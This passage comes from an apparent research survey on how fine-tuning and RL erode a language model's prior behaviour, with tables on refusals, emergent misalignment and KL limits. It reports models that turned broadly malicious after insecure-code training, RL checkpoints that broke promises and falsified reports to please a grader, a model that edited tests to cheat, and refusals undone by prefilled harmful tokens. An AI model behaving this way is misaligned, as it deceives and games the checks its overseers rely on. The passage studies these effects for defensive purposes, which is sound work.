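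The adapter had more than enough capacity for what it could learn from RL. Each attempt ends in success or failure, which gives at most one bit of information, so 50,000 attempts give at most 50,000 bits, and the adapter had about 100 million parameters. In supervised training, every action in a demonstration carries information, which may be why LoRA often learns less than full fine-tuning there.

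These results held for other robot models, altered camera positions and a sequence of 30 tasks. Models that generate continuous movements by gradually removing noise were more delicate and often needed a lower rank.

### Subspace tuning

LoRA limits how many directions can change, but training still determines which ones. In *Towards Continual Learning*, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) instead choose the directions based on the structure of the pretrained weights. Their method, *subspace tuning*, uses singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple parts. Each part takes the input's component along one direction, multiplies it by a number called a singular value, and outputs the result along one direction. The parts with the largest singular values have the strongest effect and are called *principal directions*.

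The method works as follows:

1. Before training, decompose each attention and feed-forward matrix and protect the 99% of directions with the largest singular values.
2. At each step, let the optimiser calculate its usual change, ΔW.
3. Remove any part of ΔW that reads from a protected input direction or writes to a protected output direction, then apply the rest.
4. Optionally, recalculate the protected directions from the current weights every 10 or 100 steps.

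If the columns of U and V are the protected output and input directions, and I is the identity matrix, the change in step 3 is

(I − UUᵀ) · ΔW · (I − VVᵀ).

If the method protects the first direction of a two-by-two matrix with 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, it keeps only the change to the 1, even when the optimiser's update would change all four entries. An input along the first direction then produces exactly the same output as before. In a square matrix with 4,096 rows, protecting 99% of the directions leaves 41 free on each side, so training can adjust the equivalent of only 1,681 (41 × 41) numbers. Matrices that aren't square leave more numbers to adjust.

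The order of steps 2 and 3 matters because the Adam optimiser rescales each weight's gradient separately. If designers remove the protected part from the gradient first, the rescaling puts some of it back. Chavan and colleagues showed this by training a half-billion-parameter model on eight easy sentence completions, such as the capital of France. Ordinary training raised the model's loss on unrelated sentences by 13.0 nats per token. Filtering the gradient reduced the rise to 0.72, but 69% of the weight change still involved protected directions. Filtering the optimiser's final step instead reduced the rise to 0.13.

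The main experiments trained Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, separately on science, finance, pathology and medicine. The table averages the four results. The old skills are graduate-level science, general knowledge, school mathematics, coding and following instructions.

| Training | New domain | Old skills |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 71.0% | 81.0% |
| SFT | 75.8% | 37.6% |
| Self-distillation (SDFT) | 80.1% | 60.3% |
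| SFT with subspace tuning | 75.7% | 79.6% |
| The same, recalculated every 10 steps | 79.5% | 74.9% |
| SDFT with subspace tuning | 76.0% | 80.4% |

Subspace tuning learned as much as ordinary SFT and lost almost none of the old skills. Recalculating the protected directions allowed more learning but also somewhat more forgetting, since a direction that was protected at the start can later become partly free. Across model sizes and training methods, subspace tuning also reduced KL(π0‖π) on general text by a factor of two to four, without a KL penalty. Filtering added only 1.5% to the time per step.

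The comparison may overstate the method's benefit, because the SFT runs used a learning rate of 0.00005, the rate at which Piskorz and colleagues saw heavy forgetting in small models. When Chavan and colleagues varied the rate on finance, SFT got its best new-task scores at the lowest rate, 0.00001. They acknowledge that they haven't compared fully tuned versions of the methods. The benefit was also smaller for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write long reasoning. Subspace tuning cut its average loss from 11.3 to 5.6 points after training on tool use, but made no real difference after training on science.

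### A KL penalty during supervised fine-tuning

Chavan and colleagues also tested whether a KL penalty would have the same effect. They added β · KL(π‖π0) to the SFT loss for Qwen3-8B and computed the KL term on the tokens of the training answers. In this experiment, the model scored 78.0% on old skills before training.

| β | Finance: new | Finance: old skills | Science: new | Science: old skills |
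|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.4% | 23.6% | not tested | not tested |
| 0.001 | 73.4% | 23.2% | 81.7% | 62.5% |
| 0.01 | 71.3% | 21.3% | 79.7% | 60.1% |
| 0.1 | 66.0% | 10.6% | 75.9% | 64.3% |

The penalty did not reliably protect old skills. On finance, the strongest penalty reduced learning and more than halved the average score on old skills compared with training without a penalty. The model scored 14.2% on school mathematics, compared with 41.8% without a penalty, and zero on coding, compared with 24.4%. On science, the penalty changed scores on old skills by only a few points.

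This experiment tested new-task KL on text that the model hadn't written. Marek and colleagues had much more success with KL(π0‖π) on text from the frozen model, so the result doesn't show that KL penalties generally fail in supervised training. The choice of text probably matters more than the exact value of β.

The result is even weaker evidence about RL. SFT trains the model toward one given answer, so the penalty can only stop it partway, whereas in RL a penalty can steer the policy toward a rewarded answer that needs less change.

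Subspace tuning might also add little to RL, because RL already seems to avoid the principal directions. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared language models trained by SFT with models trained by RL on checkable answers. SFT concentrated its changes on weights associated with the principal directions and rotated those directions more than RL did. RL mostly changed other weights and largely preserved the original singular values.

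When Zhu and colleagues restricted RL to the principal weights, the model learned poorly, but restricting it to small weights outside the principal directions left training on nearly the same course as unrestricted RL. An adapter method that starts from the principal directions gave no clear advantage over ordinary LoRA in RL and often became unstable at higher learning rates. So a restriction that helps SFT may not help RL, or may make it worse. Chavan and colleagues tested subspace tuning with SFT and self-distillation, but not with RL.

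### Sparse updates and rounding

RL may also change fewer weights than SFT. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training, and found that RL had changed only about 5–30% of the weights, while SFT had changed 85–94%. The RL changes were spread across almost all layers and, unlike a LoRA update, had nearly full rank. When the researchers repeated two training runs and updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got nearly the same models.

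They suggested that RL might preserve old skills by changing fewer weights, and that it changes fewer mainly because it trains on text close to the policy's own. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% of weights unchanged. A KL penalty hardly affected the share of unchanged weights, which was 69.8% with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Models usually store weights in bfloat16, which has about three significant decimal digits and can't represent a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.02 must change by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes. At a typical RL learning rate of 0.000003, that takes about 26 steps in the same direction.

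Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights had nonzero gradients at each step of RL, yet about 99% of the stored bfloat16 values stayed the same from one step to the next. The training program keeps a more precise copy of the weights, so small changes can accumulate and eventually alter the bfloat16 values. They also cite a finding from *RL's Razor* that this sparsity in the updates disappears when training uses 32-bit numbers throughout.

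The share of weights counted as unchanged also depends on the threshold used. Mukherjee and colleagues treated any difference up to 0.00001 as no change, which can hide real changes in very small weights. Zhu and colleagues used a threshold proportional to each weight and found that 54% of the weights in DeepScaleR, an RL-trained model, were unchanged. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used the fixed threshold and got 77% for the same model.

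Rounding is only part of the explanation, since even with the proportional threshold, RL left 36–92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6–19% for SFT. Zhu and colleagues also found that separate RL runs from the same starting model tended to change the same weights, even with different data and algorithms. They conclude that the pretrained model influences which regions receive larger updates, and that rounding hides the smaller changes elsewhere. These findings support the idea that RL makes small, patterned changes, but they give little reason to think that the number of untouched weights is what protects old skills.

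### Averaging the weights

A simpler method is to fine-tune freely and then average the weights from before and after:

θ = (1 − α)·θ0 + α·θ1,

where θ0 and θ1 are the old and new weights and α is between 0 and 1. If the changes are small and θ1 is the best point for the new task, both the remaining new-task loss and the old-task KL grow with the square of the distance from their respective best points. The halfway point then keeps three-quarters of the improvement on the new task and has only a quarter of the old-task KL.

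The two-weight game shows a similar benefit even though its changes are large. Training on CLOSE moved w1 from 2 to −3, which raised accuracy in CLOSE from 12% to 95% and lowered it in FAR from 98% to 27%. Averaging the two values gives a w1 of −0.5, at which the agent is correct 62% of the time in CLOSE and 82% in FAR, both higher than the average of the two policies' scores. But averaging can't produce the policy that is good at both, because that policy needs a higher w2 than either set of weights has.

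Lin and colleagues (2023) tested weight averaging on RLHF in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. Their main model, OpenLLaMA-3B, got worse at standard language tasks as RLHF raised its reward. Of the many remedies they compared, averaging the weights from before and after RLHF gave the best trade-off between reward and forgetting. They improved the trade-off further by choosing a different α for different groups of layers.

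Later work has found cases where averaging the weights once is not enough. *ORBIT* (2026) studied language models trained to retrieve items by generating their identifiers, and found that this training caused severe forgetting. Only methods that averaged the weights repeatedly during training kept both retrieval and language ability at useful levels. One of them, Soup-to-Go, had to average every 2,000 or 3,000 steps, about 1% of the run, whereas its original experiments used intervals of over 15% of the run. If training has already moved the weights far from their initial values, there may be no average of the initial and final weights that gives a good policy.

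Averaging can also slow learning without preserving more of the prior behaviour. In Hu and colleagues' robot experiments, merging old and new weights after each task led to a final success rate of 66% on the first set, compared with 81% without merging, and to slightly more forgetting.

Wu and colleagues merged separately trained 7-billion-parameter models, one pair trained by SFT and one by RL, and tested the results on school mathematics. Every merging method they tried improved on the SFT models' average score but lowered the RL models' score. The two RL models' changes were nearly orthogonal, so a plain average would keep only half of each. This is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' finding that RL runs change many of the same weights, since different runs can change those weights in different directions. It also doesn't contradict Lin and colleagues, who averaged a model with its own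 starting point rather than with another trained model.

Designers can also average the reference model instead of the policy. In *Model Soup for Better RLHF*, Chegini and colleagues (2024) replaced the usual frozen reference model in the KL penalty with an average of two separately fine-tuned models. On models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, the policy moved further and earned higher rewards than with ordinary PPO. They wanted the penalty to restrict exploration less, so these results are not evidence that averaging the reference preserves old skills.

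### Elastic Reset

*Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (2023) builds averaging into RL. The method keeps a running average of the policy's weights, updated after every step:

new average = η · old average + (1 − η) · current weights,

where η is slightly below 1. At regular intervals, it replaces the policy with this average and then sets the average back to the initial model. Training continues from the averaged policy, so the model doesn't have to learn everything again.

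Resetting the reference in a KL penalty lets the policy keep moving away from the original model, while Elastic Reset pulls the policy back toward it. With η = 0.99 and a reset every 100 steps, for example, the initial weights still make up 37% of the average when it replaces the policy.

The method earned more reward with less drift than the alternatives in a small translation task and in a larger test that rewarded positive film reviews. It also improved a technical question-answering chatbot based on LLaMA-7B. The method's success depends on the interval between resets. At η = 0.99, waiting 1,000 steps would leave almost none of the initial weights in the average, so a reset would only return the policy to an average of its recent weights.

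## Safety training as behaviour that fine-tuning can erase

A reward for correct answers to mathematics problems doesn't depend on whether the model would refuse to help with a fraud or admit that it had failed at a task. Refusals, honesty and caution are prior behaviour, like the NetHack agent's skill at Sokoban, but they are easier to lose for good. An agent that forgets Sokoban eventually scores lower, but a mathematics model usually gets the same reward after it forgets how to refuse, so the reward won't restore the refusals. Designers will notice the loss only if they test for it.

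### Lost refusals after harmless training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, gave early evidence of this with two chat models that their developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned the models for one pass through public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, then gave them 330 requests that the developers' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the harm in each answer from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share that received a 5.

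| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, which fits the later findings about gentle settings. Refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more consistently than other refusals.

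Adding examples of refusals to the training data helped only partly. With 250 of them mixed into Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 21.8% instead of 31.8%, and with 1,000 it was 22.1%, still four times the original rate. Filtering the data doesn't solve the problem either, because harmless examples contain nothing for a filter to remove. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) therefore tracks how training gradually moves the weights in dangerous directions, instead of looking for harmful content.

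### Safety training in the first few tokens

Refusals may be so fragile partly because safety training changes very little of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time. Starting the base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut its rate of harmful answers from 69% to 2%, even though that model has had no safety training. The base model could already continue a refusal, so safety training could succeed just by making the opening more likely.

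The researchers also measured KL(safety-trained‖base) at each token of a set of harmful answers and found that it was much higher at the first few tokens than later. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained model completed it harmfully 42% of the time.

The usual training methods do little to teach a model anything deeper than opening with a refusal. People who write example refusals don't start with half a harmful answer and then switch to refusing. In RL, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal gets almost no practice at recovering from a harmful opening. The game-playing agents had the same coverage problem.

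Fine-tuning can undo refusals by changing only a few probabilities. When a model was fine-tuned on deliberately harmful examples, the gradients were largest at the opening tokens, and a few updates removed most refusals. Qi, Panda and colleagues suggest that the opening tokens also matter when the data are harmless, probably because ordinary examples teach the model to start by complying.

They therefore proposed a version of SFT that restricts the opening most. Its loss for an answer with tokens y1, y2 and so on is

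−Σ (2/βt) · ln σ(βt · ln[π(yt)/π0(yt)]),

where π0 is the safety-trained model, σ is the function from the two-weight game, and βt sets the strength of the constraint at position t. The gradient is the ordinary SFT gradient multiplied by a weight, which starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was under π0. Once a token is three times as likely as before, its weight is 0.2 if βt is 2, but still 0.95 if βt is 0.1. The researchers set βt to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

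The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which answered 1.5% of harmful requests harmfully before fine-tuning.

| New task | Harmful, SFT | Harmful, constrained | Task score, SFT | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising chats | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

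The constraint prevented most of the damage on the first two tasks with little loss of task performance. On mathematics, it prevented a small loss of safety but reduced the improvement in accuracy by about a quarter. A Gemma model lost hardly any safety on these tasks even under ordinary SFT, so the size of the loss depends on the model as well as the data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial losses after LoRA training on GSM8K in two other models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its method reduced these losses by preserving the internal structure that produces refusals.

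This constraint uses only text from the new task, yet it preserved behaviour on quite different prompts. InstructGPT's KL penalty, also computed on new-task text, was much worse at preserving reading comprehension, possibly because refusals depend on a few opening tokens that are similar across prompts, while reading comprehension depends on more than how a response begins.

Developers can also design the original safety training to affect more than the first few tokens of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 artificial examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal, along with the model's own answers to ordinary requests. When they then started the model's answer with 40 harmful tokens, it continued harmfully 4.5% of the time, down from 57%. Later fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the model's safety less, though harmful data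 could still undo the safety training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between positions 20 and 100.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, and it can also make the model do harm that nobody asked for. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the second effect. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. Some of these answers gave malicious advice or asserted that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers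 to these questions. With GPT-4.1 the rate was about 50%. The researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

This broad misalignment differs from a loss of refusals. The models trained on insecure code still refused most explicitly harmful requests, while models trained to accept such requests did not become broadly misaligned. Training on secure code had no similar effect, nor did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues suggest that the models generalise from the intent the examples imply, since code that secretly harms a trusting user implies a malicious assistant.

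*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead describes the effect as the erosion of earlier safety training. To test whether safety training is necessary for the effect, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on the insecure code. It also gave misaligned answers, and more often than the chat version did. Emergent misalignment therefore can't just be the forgetting of safety training, though forgetting may add to it in chat models. The difference in rates is uncertain because the base model answered every question with code, and an answer such as a web page that displays "join my cult" could count as either insecure code or misalignment.

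Later experiments give mixed evidence on how robust the effect is. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that insecure code reduced alignment in all four models it tested, including the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment, but found it sensitive to superficial features of the data. A few good examples at first seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but most of that apparent reversal came from a difference in answer length. After correcting for length, the researchers could push models into misalignment and back repeatedly. Narrow training can clearly change behaviour broadly, but a single dataset is poor evidence of how easy the change is to reverse.

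### Defences during fine-tuning

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared defences that a company could apply when customers fine-tune its models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. One defence was a KL penalty toward the original model, computed on the customer's examples with a coefficient of 0.1. The others were:

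- Mixing in ordinary instruction data equal to 5% of the customer's data. A selective version chose examples that deliberately misaligned models predicted much worse than the aligned model did, and left out refusals.
- Adding a *persona vector*, a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to "evil" behaviour, during training only. The weights then have less need to move in that direction themselves.
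- *Inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that it is a malicious assistant, so that the bad answers fit the prompt and teach less about how to behave without it.

The table shows results averaged over the four datasets. A high rate in the trained domain is a good result for a defence, because it means the model could still learn from the examples. The last column comes from a separate, harmless task in which arithmetic symbols swap meanings.

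| Defence | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, trained domain | Incoherent, general questions | Correct, swapped symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% | 34% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% | 35% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% | 36% |
| Random ordinary data | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% | 34% |
| Selected ordinary data | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% | 36% |

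The KL penalty removed over 90% of the general misalignment, but it also cut learning of the narrow tasks almost in half and completely prevented the model from learning the arithmetic task. The original model assigns very high probability to a plus sign meaning addition, so learning the new meaning requires a large divergence. A penalty on the training examples can't distinguish that change from one that makes the model malicious.

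The penalty reduced performance much less on more natural tasks. In a test of answering questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the model scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. In RL on school mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 87.7% with the penalty and 90.7% without it. The persona vector did far worse on the mathematics task, leaving accuracy at 66% or 38%, depending on its strength, compared with 66.3% before training. Mixing in ordinary data didn't reduce accuracy.

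Selected data gave the best overall balance, although most of these figures come from single runs. The KL penalty seems to protect the model only while it is applied. Kaczér and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues, who found that a little further training without the penalty brought the misalignment back.

Good results on general questions can also hide misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed insecure code with helpful, harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings, which resembled the training data, the rate was 25%, and it was still 22% when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code. In another experiment, models were fine-tuned on insecure code and then on 10,000 good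 conversations. They passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when the prompt had cues related to code.

Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness, since prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt could trigger misalignment even when their meaning was harmless. Training on the model's own outputs reduced this but didn't eliminate it. These experiments didn't include a KL penalty or Kaczér and colleagues' selected data, so they don't show that every defence fails this way. Even so, designers who measure old-task KL to check whether a model has lost safe behaviour should include safety questions written in the style of the new training data.

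### Training the first policy to survive later changes

These defences work only if whoever does the fine-tuning uses them, and a developer who publishes a model's weights can't ensure that. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, propose building the protection into the original safety training. Let π0 be the model before safety training, π the safety-trained policy, and Q any policy that later fine-tuning might produce. Their method, *Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization* (FRPO), chooses π to maximise

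min over Q of E_Q[r] − β·KL(π‖π0), subject to KL(Q‖π) ≤ ρ,

where r is the safety-training reward and E_Q its average under Q. The policies that meet the limit ρ form a *KL ball* around π, and π's score depends on the worst of them. The limit applies to the average divergence over the safety-training prompts, so it concerns old-task KL. Q can change as much as it likes on mathematics problems.

Finding the worst Q is the earlier KL-penalised problem with the sign of the reward reversed. If λ is the price per nat, the worst policy is proportional to π(a)·e^(−r(a)/λ), which makes π's worst answers more common. The same derivation as before then replaces the average reward with

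−λ · ln E_π[e^(−r/λ)],

apart from a constant. This gives extra weight to answers with low rewards. As λ grows, it approaches the ordinary average.

Suppose one policy earns 1 on 95% of its answers and 0 on the rest, while another always earns 0.9. The first has the higher average, but at λ = 0.2 it scores only 0.58, while the second still scores 0.9. A change of 0.83 nats is enough to make the first policy fail half the time. No policy at a finite KL(Q‖π) from the second can do worse than 0.9, because it can only use answers that the second already gives.

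Sabbaghi and colleagues adapted GRPO to this objective and trained Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B chat models on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. The resulting FRPO models were about as safe as models trained with ordinary GRPO. The researchers then fine-tuned all the weights on GSM8K with plain SFT and no further protection. Throughout this fine-tuning, the FRPO models kept higher refusal rates and gave less harmful answers than the GRPO models. The advantage was larger for Mistral, though FRPO only slowed that model's loss of safety.

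The Mistral model learned about as much mathematics with FRPO as with GRPO, so the improvement didn't come from learning less. After fine-tuning, its GSM8K accuracy was 56.2% with FRPO and 55.5% with GRPO, up from about 48.5% for both. Its coding score, which the safety reward didn't measure, fell from 31.1% to 24.4% with FRPO and from 32.3% to 24.4% with GRPO. FRPO therefore seems to protect only what its reward measures.

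FRPO can also protect other skills if the reward measures them. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on mathematics with either GRPO or FRPO (λ = 2), then fine-tuned them on code. Accuracy on mathematics fell from 73% to 42.3% with GRPO, but only to 64.5% with FRPO. Both models scored about 62% on coding.

In the theory, λ equals the standard deviation of the reward divided by √(2ρ). With the observed range of divergences, this formula predicted a λ between 0.09 and 0.35 for safety training, and 0.2 worked best in the experiments. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because the prediction used the divergence per token, while ρ in the theory is the divergence over a whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, using the whole-answer divergence would make the predicted values a tenth as large.

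FRPO also can't protect against bad answers that don't appear during its training. GRPO's small groups of samples will seldom include a very rare harmful answer, though later training could make that answer common. The next section covers how little a KL budget guarantees about rare events.

### Reward-seeking over a long RL run

RL can also change the reasons for good behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies *reward-seeking*, a model's tendency to do what it believes its grader (the process that scores its outputs) will reward. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that follows the developers' intentions. To tell them apart, the researchers gave models false beliefs that put what the grader rewards in conflict with what the developers want.

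One experiment used checkpoints from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. One copy of each checkpoint was fine-tuned on invented documents in which the grader rewarded completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. A second copy was fine-tuned on documents that reversed the two preferences. Each model then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task.

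| Checkpoint | Broke promise, grader rewards completion | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. The researchers also instilled beliefs about trivial matters, such as whether the grader preferred single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or the law. Their preferences among the other three changed much less, so greater responsiveness to the documents in general doesn't explain the later checkpoints' shift towards the grader.

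This is good evidence that reward-seeking grew during the run, but it doesn't show that RL erased an earlier disposition to be honest. The checkpoints had no safety training to lose. The early checkpoint also broke its promise more often before fine-tuning on the documents than after fine-tuning on either version of them, so it wasn't an honest starting point. The researchers didn't compare runs with and without a KL penalty. The evidence for the trend comes from one RL run and mostly short coding tasks, and fine-tuning on the documents may have changed the models in other ways.

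Another comparison in the same paper comes closer to showing a change in an existing disposition. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had used RL to train gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat by editing the tests. On a coding-style question, beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's choices by 33 percentage points and the cheating model's by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shift grew from 2 to 15 points. However, this test measured style, not honesty.

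The o3 results also show a weakness in using behaviour to judge how close a policy has stayed to its earlier version. When the documents suggested that the grader rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the early one. A designer who tested only that condition would conclude that honesty had improved. Similarly, a KL penalty on prompts where the grader and the developers agree may not reveal that a policy has started to follow the grader.

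### Real conflicts and avoidable losses

The conflict in the promise test is real because the model can't finish the task without breaking its word. A grader that checks only whether the code works therefore rewards dishonesty. Staying close to an honest policy would limit the damage, but the designers would have to accept unfinished tasks or change the reward to remove the conflict. Training for helpfulness can create a milder conflict, because raters may prefer compliance where safety training favoured refusal. When Sabbaghi and colleagues used RL to make their models more helpful, the settings that preserved safety better produced slightly smaller gains in helpfulness.

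Qi, Panda and colleagues' constrained models learned to summarise chats and write database queries while still refusing harmful requests. This shows that most of the drop in refusals under ordinary SFT was avoidable. Failing to find such models would have been much weaker evidence that the drop was unavoidable, since a better method might still have found them.

Insecure code falls in between. Writing it for a user who expects safe code conflicts with honesty, but claiming that AI should enslave humans isn't part of the task. Training with the data Kaczér and colleagues selected kept the narrow behaviour and removed most of the general misalignment, so most of the spread seems avoidable, at least on the questions they asked. Changing only the pace of training may not be enough to prevent it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning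 schedules on one narrow dataset and found no strong runs that were better aligned in general while fitting the training data equally well.

One possible reason is that a model can become broadly misaligned with a smaller change to its weights than it needs to become misaligned in only one domain, a finding that Kaczér and colleagues attribute to Soligo and colleagues. If so, a penalty on the distance the weights move could favour the more dangerous solution.

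## When the reward or the reference policy is wrong

A limit on KL(π‖π0) restricts how common a rare harmful answer can become, but much less tightly than a budget of a few nats may suggest.

### What a KL budget guarantees

Take any event, such as the policy recommending a dangerous dose of a drug. Let p be its probability under the reference policy and q its probability after fine-tuning. Now sort every possible output into two groups, according to whether the event happens. Merging outputs into groups never increases a KL divergence, because it only discards differences within each group. So if KL(π‖π0) is at most K nats,

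q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] ≤ K.

The table shows the largest q that meets this condition.

| Probability under the reference | 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7% | 22% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 52% |

A policy can reach these limits by raising the probability of every output in the event by one factor and lowering the probability of every other output by another. The limit depends on the logarithm of p, so even an event that is very rare under the reference policy can become fairly common. To guarantee that a one-in-a-million event at most doubles in frequency, designers would need a budget of about 0.0000004 nats, which would prevent almost all learning. Budgets used in practice are far larger. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 nats when they trained for vivid description and 10 when they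 trained for positive sentiment.

These figures are worst cases. Fine-tuning usually makes a rare event common only if the reward favours it. If the reward is accurate, that may be what the designers want, as when a model learns to find correct proofs it used to miss. But the budget allows the same increase in dangerous advice that was equally rare.

A limit on KL(π0‖π) gives even less protection because it penalises new behaviour only lightly. A limit of 1 nat would let the probability of the one-in-a-million event rise to 63%.

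### Overoptimisation

*Overoptimisation* happens when training keeps raising a proxy reward while the true reward falls. Measuring it with human judges is expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of answers and used them as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, mostly without a KL penalty.

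The true reward rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. With d as the square root of KL(π‖π0), it closely followed

d·(a − b·ln d) for RL,

d·(a − b·d) for best-of-n.

*Best-of-n* means generating n answers and keeping the one that the proxy scores highest. The constants a and b depend on the proxy, and a larger b brings the decline sooner. In the RL formula, the improvement peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and is gone at e times that distance, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to about 6 nats, then used it to predict results up to 10 nats.

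Larger proxy reward models and more training data both led to higher true rewards. A larger policy gained less because it started with a higher true reward, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence. With RL, the true reward rose and then fell at much larger divergences than with best-of-n, so a divergence limit that is safe for one method may be too large or too small for another.

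In a separate set of runs, Gao and colleagues added KL penalties of different strengths. At any given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the true reward. It affected the true reward only by making the policy settle earlier, as stopping training would have done. They caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. The result also concerns only the reward on the training prompts, and they didn't test whether the penalty preserved other skills.

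Random error in the proxy can't fully explain the decline. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting answers for a high proxy reward would then raise the true reward by half as much as the proxy reward on average, so the true reward would never fall, however strong the selection. Gao and colleagues suspect that the decline comes mainly from proxies that fail on unfamiliar answers. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps.

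Retraining the proxy on answers from the current policy should therefore help. If designers split the same total distance d into k equal stages and train a new proxy for each, the RL formula predicts an additional true reward of b·d·ln k. This assumes that a and b stay the same across stages and that the distances add up.

New labels don't help if they reward the wrong thing. Ziegler and colleagues found that people preferred the fine-tuned model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, though the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences. Copying made the summaries accurate, but the researchers also suspected that people were checking for copied sentences as a quick way to judge accuracy. The experiments by Gao and colleagues exclude this kind of error because they treat the large reward model's scores as correct by definition.

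Methods without a separate reward model can overoptimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality. The RL formula fitted the results well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. A correction for answer length changed the trade-off but didn't prevent overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

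### Matching the budget to the data

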